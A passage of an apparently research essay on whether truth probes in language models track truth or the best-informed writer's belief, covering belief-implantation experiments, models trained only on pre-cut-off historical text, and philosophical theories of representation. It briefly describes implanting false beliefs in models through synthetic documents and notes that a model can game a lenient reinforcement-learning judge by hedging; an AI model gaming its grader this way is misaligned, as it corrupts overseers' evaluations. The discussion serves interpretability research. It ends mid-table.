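A table of orbits that gives 11.9 years therefore contradicts the false law, even if it never mentions gravity. For a model that can work this out, the table is a reason to lower T for the false law. S, in contrast, is low because physicists assert the square law.

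The egregious claims Slocum tested mostly conflict with both kinds of knowledge, so the difficulty of implanting them fits both readings. The Kansas claim also contradicted published reports that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, yet it was much easier to implant. A claim may be hard to implant when it conflicts with many other facts, or only when many writers have denied it. The experiments did not vary these two conditions separately.

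The documents could also explain away conflicts between an implanted claim and other facts. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions partly to deal with side effects, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of Earth's year. When the researchers later pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models usually kept the claim and offered a vague way to reconcile the two.

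The models responded much more to a web search that returned a detailed account of the true version. But a search result supporting the false version also persuaded the original model, which had never been trained on the claim. The models seem to give great weight to authoritative text in their context, whether it supports the true version or the false one.

### Varying testimony and evidence separately

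A sharper experiment would keep the testimony the same and change the evidence. It could use a collection of documents about many invented lakes. Guidebooks and geographers would assert or deny that a lake is more than 100 metres deep. Boat crews would record depth measurements that support or contradict this claim, but never state the conclusion. For each lake, the experimenter would choose at random whether the testimony asserts the claim and whether the measurements support it.

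The model must also be able to learn how far to trust each source. The collection could include other lakes that engineers later drained and measured. Suppose these show that the geographers are right 90% of the time and the crews' measurements point the right way 95% of the time, with independent errors. If half of all the lakes are that deep, an ideal reader would arrive at these values of T:

| | Measurements support the claim | Measurements contradict the claim |
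|---|---|---|
| **Geographers assert it** | 99% | 32% |
| **Geographers deny it** | 68% | 1% |

If geographers are the most reliable writers on lakes, S is close to 1 throughout the top row and close to 0 throughout the bottom row. A Truth variable should score a lake that only the measurements support above one that only the geographers support, since 68% is more than 32%, while a Source variable should put them in the opposite order. This difference in order distinguishes the two readings even if the probe is not calibrated.

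The important result is whether the probe's output changes with the measurements while the geographers' opinion stays the same. The effect of testimony alone would not settle the question, because T responds to testimony too. If the measurements support the claim, T rises from 68% to 99% when the geographers assert it instead of denying it.

The experimenter should fit the probe to the original model and then leave the probe unchanged, as Kumar and colleagues did. The amount of text on each side should also vary independently of who is right. Otherwise a variable that tracks the more common claim could be mistaken for one that tracks the truth or the best-informed writer's belief. Asking the model what the geographers wrote and what the crews recorded would confirm that it had learned both.

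The experiment also needs a comparison model trained on the measurements without any testimony. If the probe does not respond to the depth of the lakes in that model, the model may never have drawn the conclusion from the measurements. A failure to respond in the main experiment would then not show whether the variable tracks sources. This is a real risk because truth directions are unreliable when a judgement depends on intermediate steps.

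One could also object that the geographers are not the best-informed writers. A crew member who measured the lake knows its depth better than they do, and would deny a false claim about it if asked. A Source variable that stood for the crew member's opinion would follow the measurements, just as T does.

The experimenter could avoid this by dividing the evidence between writers. For example, one crew records that its rope reached the bottom of the lake after 40 knots, and the ropemaker writes in a separate document that the knots are 1.5 metres apart. Together these imply a depth of 60 metres, but neither writer knows it. If the probe's output agreed with this combined evidence rather than with the geographers, it would match T and no individual writer in the collection. But the model would have to connect the two documents, so a Truth variable would be more likely to fail the test because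 the model didn't make the inference.

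## Models trained only on texts from before a discovery

The lakes have to be invented because nobody can list the mistakes that today's experts are making. Earlier experts' mistakes are easy to list, but a modern model's training text includes the corrections. A historical model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. If that date is 1940, the best-informed biologists in the training text put the number of human chromosomes at 48, and we now know that it is 46. Experimenters can therefore test the model on statements whose truth is now known but which the best-informed writers in its training text got wrong.

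A model trained only on textbooks from 1940 should have a high T for 48 as well as a high S, so a cut-off date alone doesn't make T and S differ. The two readings make different predictions only where the old text, or information the experimenter adds to the prompt, supports a conclusion that experts of the time had not reached.

### Conclusions that no author had drawn

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found such a conclusion about Raynaud's phenomenon, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers. *EpiphaNet* describes the search. Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Articles about blood that never mentioned Raynaud's showed that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, the two literatures suggested that fish oil might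 help these patients, but their authors were unaware of each other. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. He found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

A small trial soon supported the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil and measured how long they could tolerate cold. The median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack at one of the later visits in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

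Before 1986, S was close to zero for "fish oil helps people with Raynaud's", because no specialist asserted it. T should have been higher, though not necessarily high. The argument holds only if fish oil thins the blood, thick blood contributes to the attacks, and the effect is large enough to matter. With invented probabilities of 90%, 50% and 50% for these steps, the whole argument has a 22.5% chance of holding. A probe that classifies statements as true or false would still classify this one as false. To detect that the model had made the connection, an experimenter would have to compare the claim's score with the scores of similar claims that the literature does not support.

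Later attempts to automate the search show how hard such connections are to pick out. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked topics by how many intermediate topics they shared with Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined measure of association ranked it 1,512th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to discard unhelpful intermediate topics. Fish oil then ranked between 45th and 141st, depending on the filters. A literature implies many possible links, most of them worthless, and a model can predict almost all of its training text without working out any of them.

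Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tested predictions of this kind with a series of cut-off dates. They used Word2vec, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. They then ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. For each cut-off year, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers were on average about eight times as likely to study one of these as a randomly chosen unstudied material.

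This is good evidence that old abstracts contain clues to later research. But the predictions were scored by whether researchers went on to study a material, not by whether it worked. A material that resembles known thermoelectrics is an obvious thing to try next, so the method may have predicted what specialists would soon write about. To separate T from S, we need cases where predictions are scored against how the world turned out to be.

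### Four families of historical models

Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 is a poor substitute for training one without later texts. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such prompts do not reliably keep later knowledge out of the answers. In 2025 and 2026, several teams instead trained models from scratch on texts from before a cutoff date.

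| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 |

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text is about 98% books from Harvard's library. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to see how a model with nineteenth-century knowledge would respond to twentieth-century physics.

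All of these models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues gave several of them grade-school science questions, most of which have four options. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the easier set correctly and 27.9% of the harder set, where guessing would score about 25%. Talkie scored 55.8% and 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77.4% and 51.6%.

Unfamiliar language may explain part of the gap. Luo and colleagues took a test of common sense, removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, and rewrote the rest in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The training text also contains errors because software transcribes it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on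 human transcriptions of the same pages with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%.

A historical model may agree with its period's experts because it never learned the contrary evidence or could not process it. When Luo and colleagues asked Talkie about historical events from before its cut-off, even the version its developers had tuned to answer questions could date and describe only 34.5% of them correctly. The best figure for TypewriterLM was 6.2%.

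### Relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a model with a cut-off. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes the test as giving an AI system all the knowledge that existed before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

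The planet Mercury shows why this bears on T and S. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around its orbit. Astronomers had found well before 1911 that it moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). According to general relativity, each orbit adds an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the result is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 arcseconds.

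All the numbers in this calculation were in print by 1911, so a system that arrived at the theory could have checked it against an old measurement without a new experiment. Its T for the theory should then have risen sharply, since the formula contains no adjustable constant that could have produced the match. S would have stayed near zero, because no physicist had stated the theory and a popular explanation of Mercury's motion was a cloud of dust near the Sun.

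*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) treats either result of such a test as informative. If AI systems could rediscover old theories but found no new ones, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test. The results are less useful for finding out what a model represents, because a model may fail from being bad at physics, or may produce the right equations without any internal variable marking them as true.

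### Hla's physics problems

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* counts Machina Mirabilis, Hla's project with GPT-1900, as an attempt at the 1911 test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model has to work out why that physics fails. One problem is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy, but it only frees more electrons. Other problems concern radioactive decay and the radiation from hot bodies.

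This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The score comes from the training step with the highest evaluation result, so luck probably helped. Any reward for correct physics also passes on a little information from after the cut-off, because whoever or whatever assigns it must know the later physics. A model can also exploit a lenient judge by hedging, for instance by mentioning several explanations so that one is more likely to be right. Such an answer is weak evidence of what the model takes to be true.

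The cut-off is not exact. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the base for Hla's physics reasoning models was also further trained on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had published his quantum formula for the radiation from hot bodies, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as the transformation of one element into another. The training texts might therefore have included the solutions to two of the three puzzles.

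### Later knowledge in old books

Modern text that leaks into the training data matters more for a test of truth than for most uses of a historical model. If a probe on Talkie classified a mistaken belief of 1930 as false, the reason could be a single modern footnote in that data.

Modern text can get into the training data in many ways. Scanned books carry library stamps and new introductions, and some catalogue dates are wrong. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's leaked knowledge of the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals and other serials. The catalogue dated every volume of a series by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, along with some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

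Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, made an unusually careful estimate of how much later text remains after filtering. Before training, Kocur searched a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 for modern words, publishers' notices and late dates. A later check of the part taken from a library of transcribed literature still found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, including volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They made up 0.04% of the whole corpus, and the upper bound for later text from this library was 0.38%. If 0.04% of Talkie's training text were too recent, that would be about 100 million tokens, enough for hundreds of textbooks.

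The usual test for leaks is to ask a model about events after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues found that no historical model could correctly date and describe more than 0.1% of them. But a model that retains little of its training text will also reveal little of what leaked into it. The untuned TypewriterLM correctly dated and described only 0.9% of events from before its cut-off. If 10% of the 1,168 later events had leaked, and the model retained them as well as the earlier ones, it would be expected to get only about one right, so a score of zero would hardly rule out a leak of that size. Luo and colleagues' result is more reassuring for the question-answering version of Talkie, which retains far more.

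Further training can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version spoke in lists, as modern chatbots do. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the answers they trained on to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. An experimenter can avoid the problem by probing a base model, which has had no such training.

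*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well models represent English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the score depended on the probability they gave to each possible answer, but commercial models did much better than them when the models had to write the answer themselves. A historical model may therefore have learned more about its period than its writing shows, and the probabilities it gives to possible answers may be a better measure of what it learned.

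### Real and invented events in Classical Chinese

No published study appears to have looked for a truth direction in a historical model. The closest is probably *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), in which Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. They measured the model's perplexity rather than training a probe. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token, so it is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

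The researchers wrote 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added a fictional action to a real event. In one of these mixed descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones. Yet expressions of doubt such as "I do not know" appeared less often in its answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in its answers to familiar ones (8.3%), apparently because officials in the old texts use them out of politeness before giving a confident answer.

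Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes facts as well as sentence patterns. They checked that full descriptions of the real events hardly ever appear in the training text, but parts of them do. The phrase for the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appears 40 times, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appears. Familiar wording could explain part of the difference between real and invented events. A legend that every chronicle repeats would also have a low perplexity. The measurement therefore separates what the chronicles record from what they don't, but it cannot show whether the model would ever doubt them.

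### A probe on a model from 1930

Talkie is convenient for the missing experiment because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* also includes a modern model with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation but on recent web pages. The experimenter would fit a separate truth probe to each base model.

The training statements should be ones that specialists accepted or rejected in 1930 and still do. Statements about the boiling point of water or the sums of small numbers qualify, but "Karachi is in Pakistan" does not, because Pakistan did not exist in 1930. Half of the statements should use the wording of the period. If the probe on Talkie cannot classify uncontested statements on new topics, the experiment should stop, because the model may have no general truth direction to test.

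The probe would then score statements of four kinds.

| | Accepted in 1930 | Rejected in 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Water contains hydrogen." | "The continents move relative to each other." |
| **False** | "Humans have 48 chromosomes." | "The Sun orbits the Earth." |

A probe that reads S should follow the columns, and so should a probe that reads T wherever the old text gives no reason to doubt the specialists. For instance, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, but astronomers in 1930 thought that the planet always kept the same side towards the Sun. Radar showed in the 1960s that they were wrong. No text from before then could have settled the matter for Talkie, so both readings predict a low score for the true statement.

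The statement about Mercury also sounds false, and Wen and colleagues found that models can switch during training between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true. Pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as 46 versus 48 chromosomes, reduce this problem. They also make it easier to match topics, which *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found difficult for truths that an era had rejected.

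The decisive step is to put the missing observations in the prompt. Suppose that Talkie gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 48 chromosomes over 46, and that the prompt then includes reports of cells in which a biologist counted 46. Even a careful count can be wrong, so assume that a count of 46 is seven times as likely if the true number is 46 as if it is 48. If the errors are independent, T for "48" should fall as follows.

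| Cells with a count of 46 | T for "48" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

S should stay near 99%, since the specialists of 1930 have not seen these cells. A real experiment would need counts by several different methods, because errors from a single method might not be independent. If there is a 5% chance that the biologist's method always destroys two chromosomes, even a thousand such cells can multiply the odds against "48" by at most 20. T for "48" would stay at about 83%, and a model that kept to the textbook count would be reasoning well.

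The experiment also needs prompts in which the number 46 appears equally often but has nothing to do with human cells, perhaps as the number of a microscope slide. Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text can change a truth probe's output about as much as relevant premises do, so only the difference in output between the two kinds of prompt would count as evidence.

### Reading the results

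Suppose the probe on Talkie continues to favour 48 whatever the prompt contains. A Source variable would produce this result, but so would an inability to use the counts. To check whether Talkie can use them, the experimenter can report the same kind of counts for an invented species of fern, which no textbook describes. If the probe doesn't respond to those counts either, Talkie lacks the ability and the result is uninformative. If the probe follows the counts for the fern but not for humans, even with several methods of counting, the source reading becomes more likely. This would still not establish it, because Talkie might have a Truth variable and give old textbooks too much weight.

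The modern twin provides another check, because its probe should favour 46 with no observations in the prompt. If it does not, these statements may be too difficult for a model of this size. The comparison is imperfect because the twin was trained on web pages and Talkie on scanned books. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off. The Ranke-4B models may come closer, as they form one family with several cut-offs. A discovery made between two cut-offs should show up in the later model but not in the earlier one, unless later text leaked into its training data.

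A probe that favoured 46 before any counts appeared would be the most surprising result, and the most likely explanation would be that later text had leaked into the training data. Continental drift is harder to interpret. Alfred Wegener had argued for it since 1912 from the fit of the coastlines and from matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, but most geologists were unconvinced. If the probe scored drift as true, Talkie's representation might match the evidence better than most geologists' opinions did. But Talkie might also be representing what Wegener would assert. A variable that represented Wegener's opinions would not be a Truth variable, even though he was right about drift.

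If the probe favours 48 chromosomes at first and moves to 46 as the counts in the prompt accumulate, the expert consensus of 1930 no longer explains its output well. Someone who thinks the model represents the best-informed writer's beliefs can reply that the prompt has introduced a better-informed writer. The biologist who made the counts knows more than the textbooks, and the model may be representing what that biologist would assert.

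The experimenter can answer this by changing what the biologist concludes. In the revised prompt, the biologist reports the same counts of 46 but assumes that two chromosomes went missing each time, and asserts that the number is 48, in agreement with the textbooks and specialists of 1930. If the probe's output still moves towards 46, and moves further as the evidence becomes more varied, neither the specialists' opinion nor the biologist's explains the change.

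This result is still consistent with one version of the source reading, in which the model could be simulating a writer who appears nowhere in the text but has seen the same counts and interprets them correctly. But to represent what that writer would assert, the model itself has to infer what the counts support.

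## Cases where truth and the best-informed belief cannot come apart

A writer who has seen everything the model has seen and reasons equally well would always reach the model's own estimate, so no experiment can distinguish that writer's belief from the estimate. Truth and the best-informed writer's belief agree when the writer knows everything, and often when writers create the fact in question. If a fact left no evidence, nobody can check whether the two agree. Only some of these agreements would survive a change in circumstances.

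### The same evidence and the same reasoning

Suppose two weather stations run the same program on the same readings. If one computes a 70% chance of rain, the other will publish 70%, so "the chance of rain" and "the figure the other station will publish" have the same value every day. They are still different quantities, because a power cut at the other station would affect only the published figure.

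A writer who has all of a model's evidence and can reason from it equally well will give each statement the same probability that the model does. New evidence will change both probabilities by the same amount.

T and S can still differ, because S is the probability that the writer would assert the statement. If the writer asserts only what is at least 95% likely, S is near 1 when T is 0.99 and near 0 when T is 0.8. A well-calibrated probe could distinguish S, which jumps at the threshold, from T, which rises gradually. But it could not distinguish T from the writer's confidence, because the two are always equal here.

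Real specialists rarely meet the condition, because they have read far less than a large model and have handled specimens and instruments that no text describes.

### Facts that left no trace

Julius Caesar drank either an even or an odd number of cups of water on his tenth birthday, and nobody wrote down which. As with the number of stars in the Milky Way, T should be about 0.5 for each answer and S should be near zero. A probe's output could match either pattern, but nobody can score T against the facts without knowing the correct answer.

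For some facts of this kind, one answer is more likely than the other. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so T should be about 0.9 for "the first person to set foot in Iceland was right-handed" and about 0.1 for "left-handed". S is again near zero for both. An experimenter could check whether a probe scores the right-handed claim highest, the claim about an even number of cups second, and the left-handed claim lowest, without knowing whether any of them is true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using unanswerable claims in a similar way to test calibration. A Source variable would fail such a test, but a variable for a well-informed writer's confidence would pass, because a historian who had to give probabilities would give the same ones as T.

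Even if no text contains evidence of a fact, there may be evidence elsewhere. No document from 1930 could have revealed how long a day on Mercury lasts, but astronomers later measured it with radar. Such measurements can show whether a model's past estimates were well calibrated, but they can't distinguish those estimates from the confidence of a writer who had no better evidence.

### Truth as the end of inquiry

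A writer who knows everything and asserts exactly what is true agrees with the truth by definition. Some philosophers have proposed that truth itself depends on what suitably ideal people would believe. Charles Sanders Peirce held that truth is what inquirers would agree on if inquiry were carried as far as it could go, and Hilary Putnam proposed that it is what we would believe under ideal conditions for finding out. On these theories, the ideal writer's beliefs must match the truth, because being true consists in being what such a writer would believe.

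The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) places such theories between two unattractive extremes. Equating truth with what God would know explains nothing, and equating it with what people actually know leaves nothing to discover. The theories in between seem to require that every truth is at least knowable. The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that threatens this requirement. (Alonzo Church had sent him the earliest version in 1945, as the anonymous referee of a paper.)

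Suppose Caesar's number of cups was even and nobody ever knows it. Then the following sentence is true:

"The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even."

If every truth is knowable, it must be possible for someone to know this one. That person would have to know both halves. Knowing the first half means knowing that the number was even. But people can only know what is true, so knowing the second half means that nobody ever knows the number was even. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the whole sentence. Anyone who maintains that every truth is knowable must therefore deny that there are any unknown truths. In symbols, with K for "someone at some time knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that":

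∀p (p → ◇Kp) implies ∀p (p → Kp)

Replacing "knows" with "rationally believes" leads to related paradoxes, so the problem is not limited to theories about knowledge.

Dorothy Edgington replied by distinguishing the situation a person is in from the situation their knowledge is about. In another possible history, a servant counted the cups, and someone there could know that in our history the number was even and nobody ever found out. Timothy Williamson objected that it is unclear how someone in a merely possible history could think specifically about ours, since nothing causally connects the two.

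Neil Tennant instead limited the principle to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's sentence. Critics called the limit arbitrary. Tennant answered that philosophers often restrict principles in this way, and that the real dispute is whether any truth is unknowable for reasons other than its logical form. The example of Caesar's cups would be a good test of that question.

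Intuitionists, who reject the rule that two negations cancel out, can avoid the final step of Fitch's argument. But they must still accept that a claim is not true if nobody ever knows it, so if nobody ever knows whether the number of cups is even or odd, it is neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no consensus on whether the argument goes wrong, or where.

On Peirce's theory, truth is whatever inquirers would accept at the ideal limit of inquiry. Truth can still differ from expert consensus on this theory, because today's specialists have not reached that limit. Biologists in 1940 believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the claim was already false on Peirce's theory because further inquiry would reject it. Whether language models represent truth or the best-informed belief is therefore mostly a separate question from whether Peirce was right.

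### Facts that writers make

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to writers. Biologists now write that humans have 46 chromosomes because humans do. But it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he does. Biologists can be wrong about chromosomes, but Conan Doyle could hardly have been wrong about the address when he made it up. In the formula T(p) = a × S(p) + b × (1 − S(p)), a is 1 when an author makes things true in a story by writing them.

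The value of b is less obvious, because stories imply more than they state. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), David Lewis proposed roughly that a claim is true in a story if it would be true in a world where someone tells the story as known fact and which is otherwise as much like ours as possible. Conan Doyle never wrote that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but it is true in the stories because Baker Street really is nearer to Paddington.

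An author can be wrong about their own story. In *The Adventure of the Speckled Band*, Holmes concludes that a deadly snake reached its victim by a bell rope. Lewis discusses the objection that a real snake of that species could not climb a rope. If the world of the story is otherwise like ours, Holmes was wrong, though Conan Doyle presumably thought he was right. Lewis also offers a version of his account that fills gaps in the story with the beliefs generally held in the community where it originated. Under that version, Holmes would be right.

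Some questions about a story have no answer. Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that Holmes has a definite even or odd number of hairs on his head. "In the stories, the number is even" and "in the stories, the number is odd" are then both untrue, so T is near zero for both, and so is S. For a real person, T would be about 0.5 for each. Pairs of opposite claims can therefore reveal a Source variable when they are about real things, such as stars, but not when they are about details a story leaves undetermined.

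Some facts are also created by a community, and a single writer can get them wrong. Many Americans use "nonplussed" to mean "unfazed", and their usage makes that one of the word's meanings. A dictionary editor who lists only "bewildered" has missed it, so T can differ from what the editor would assert. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the writer's own declaration creates the fact, as when a contract states that "the Property" means the house at 12 Mill Lane. Researchers who want to separate T from S should leave out such declarations, along with anything an author states outright about a fictional world.

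### Flies and small dark things

If two quantities always have the same value, a probe's output can't show which of them an internal variable represents. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, often using the example of whether a frog's visual system represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a puzzle that Jerry Fodor raised about such a frog. Suppose that, where the frog lives, all flies and only flies are small, dark and moving. Does the signal in its visual system mean "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing"? If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past and the frog snaps at it, the frog has made a mistake if the signal means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

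A related problem is deciding which step in a chain of causes a signal indicates. When a frog sees a fly, light bounces off the fly, strikes the frog's retina and makes cells fire, and the signal depends on every step. Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet can draw the bacteria upward instead, and they die. This is an error if their magnets indicate where oxygen-free sediment is, but the magnets are working perfectly if they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

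The chain leading to a language model's internal variable looks like this:

the number of chromosomes → biologists' beliefs → textbooks → activations

The truth reading picks the most distant cause, and the source reading picks a nearer one. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose.

### What caused the variable

The simplest proposal is that a signal represents whatever causes it. An earlier version of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails. If crumpled paper blowing down a street makes someone think "cat", on this theory the thought means "cat or crumpled paper", so it isn't mistaken. Similarly, if textbooks caused a model's variable to be high for "48 chromosomes", the variable would represent "true or in the textbooks", and the model could not be wrong.

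One might instead argue that a model trained on text can represent only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it from others. A language model likewise learns of it from what people have written, so it could represent facts about uranium, as the truth reading requires. But what people write also depends on what they believe about uranium, so the source reading remains possible too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that words correspond only loosely to things, since people often write about what is absent, future or fictional.

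Theories that rely only on history also have trouble with Swampman, an exact replica of a person formed by chance. Swampman would work just as the person does but would have no past that could give its thoughts meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that language models pose a similar problem for any theory based only on evolutionary history, and that content also depends on what a system does with an internal state.

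### What training selected

Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds, but only the pumping explains why evolution kept them, so only pumping is their function. On this approach, a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière require that an internal state carry information about something in the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

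For a language model, the selection happens in training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" now names the wrong capital but still succeeds at predicting text, which is all that pre-training selects for. Williams argues that training on human ratings, by contrast, can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because raters reject false answers for being false.

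But raters can reject only what they believe is false, so by Williams's own standard this training selects for matching the raters.

A model's overall task also doesn't determine what each of its variables represents. Williams notes that a model imitating someone with poor geography might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about people. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and tracking the truth sometimes helped them do so.

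Karen Neander proposed a rule for deciding whether a signal represents a near or a distant cause. Suppose evolution selected a visual system for responding both to flies and to the light from them. The signal represents the fly if responding to the light was the means of responding to the fly, and not the reverse. Neander intended the rule for perception, but it can also be applied to language models. In pre-training, the number of chromosomes is useful only because it helps predict what biologists write. Responding to the fact is then a means of responding to the writers, which favours the source reading. In training on answers that a program checks, responding to what specialists wrote is a means of getting the fact right, which favours the truth reading. Two models with identical weights could therefore represent different things because they were trained differently, and no probe could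 detect the difference.

Theories based on function give different answers even for the frog's signal. Neander's theory implies that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious. Ruth Millikan looked instead at the part of the frog that uses the signal, the tongue. The tongue helped ancestral frogs survive when the signal coincided with food, so on her theory the signal means "frog food".

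Dretske suggested that a signal in a creature can represent a distant cause if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that cause. No fixed list of nearer causes would then cover everything the signal responds to. The equivalent in a language model would be a variable that responds to textbooks, cell counts, measurements and proofs, and to new kinds of evidence as they appear. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite. Similarly, a model's training stops when its developers fix its weights, although a prompt can still give it a new kind of evidence.

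### What the model does with it

How a model uses a variable is easier to investigate than its history. Williams separates two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the structure. Slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they don't represent anything. The second is whether the model succeeds because the structure matches something in particular.

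Williams finds some evidence on the first question in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a model added to its activations when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

For the second question, Williams proposes two separate adjustments to a model's activations. One makes them fit the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and the other makes them fit the statistics of how the names appear together. Whichever adjustment improves performance more shows what the model relies on. The measure of performance has to suit the model's training, so a model that has only been pre-trained should be measured on how well it predicts text.

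Chen, Gan and colleagues shifted two language models' activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But Williams points out that the researchers judged the answers by real geography, although both models had only learned to predict text, and that they did not test the rival explanation based on word statistics.

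Williams's test works only if the two structures differ somewhere, as they probably do for Australia, whose name may appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If T and another quantity have the same value for every statement, no adjustment can bring the activations closer to one without bringing them equally close to the other. If they differ on some statements, an experimenter can find out what the variable represents for those statements. The experimenter can then reasonably assume that it represents the same thing for the rest, provided that the model uses the same variable in the same way.

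Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees. Most of the conditions do not distinguish T from S.

| Condition | What it requires | Would a Source variable meet it? |
|---|---|---|
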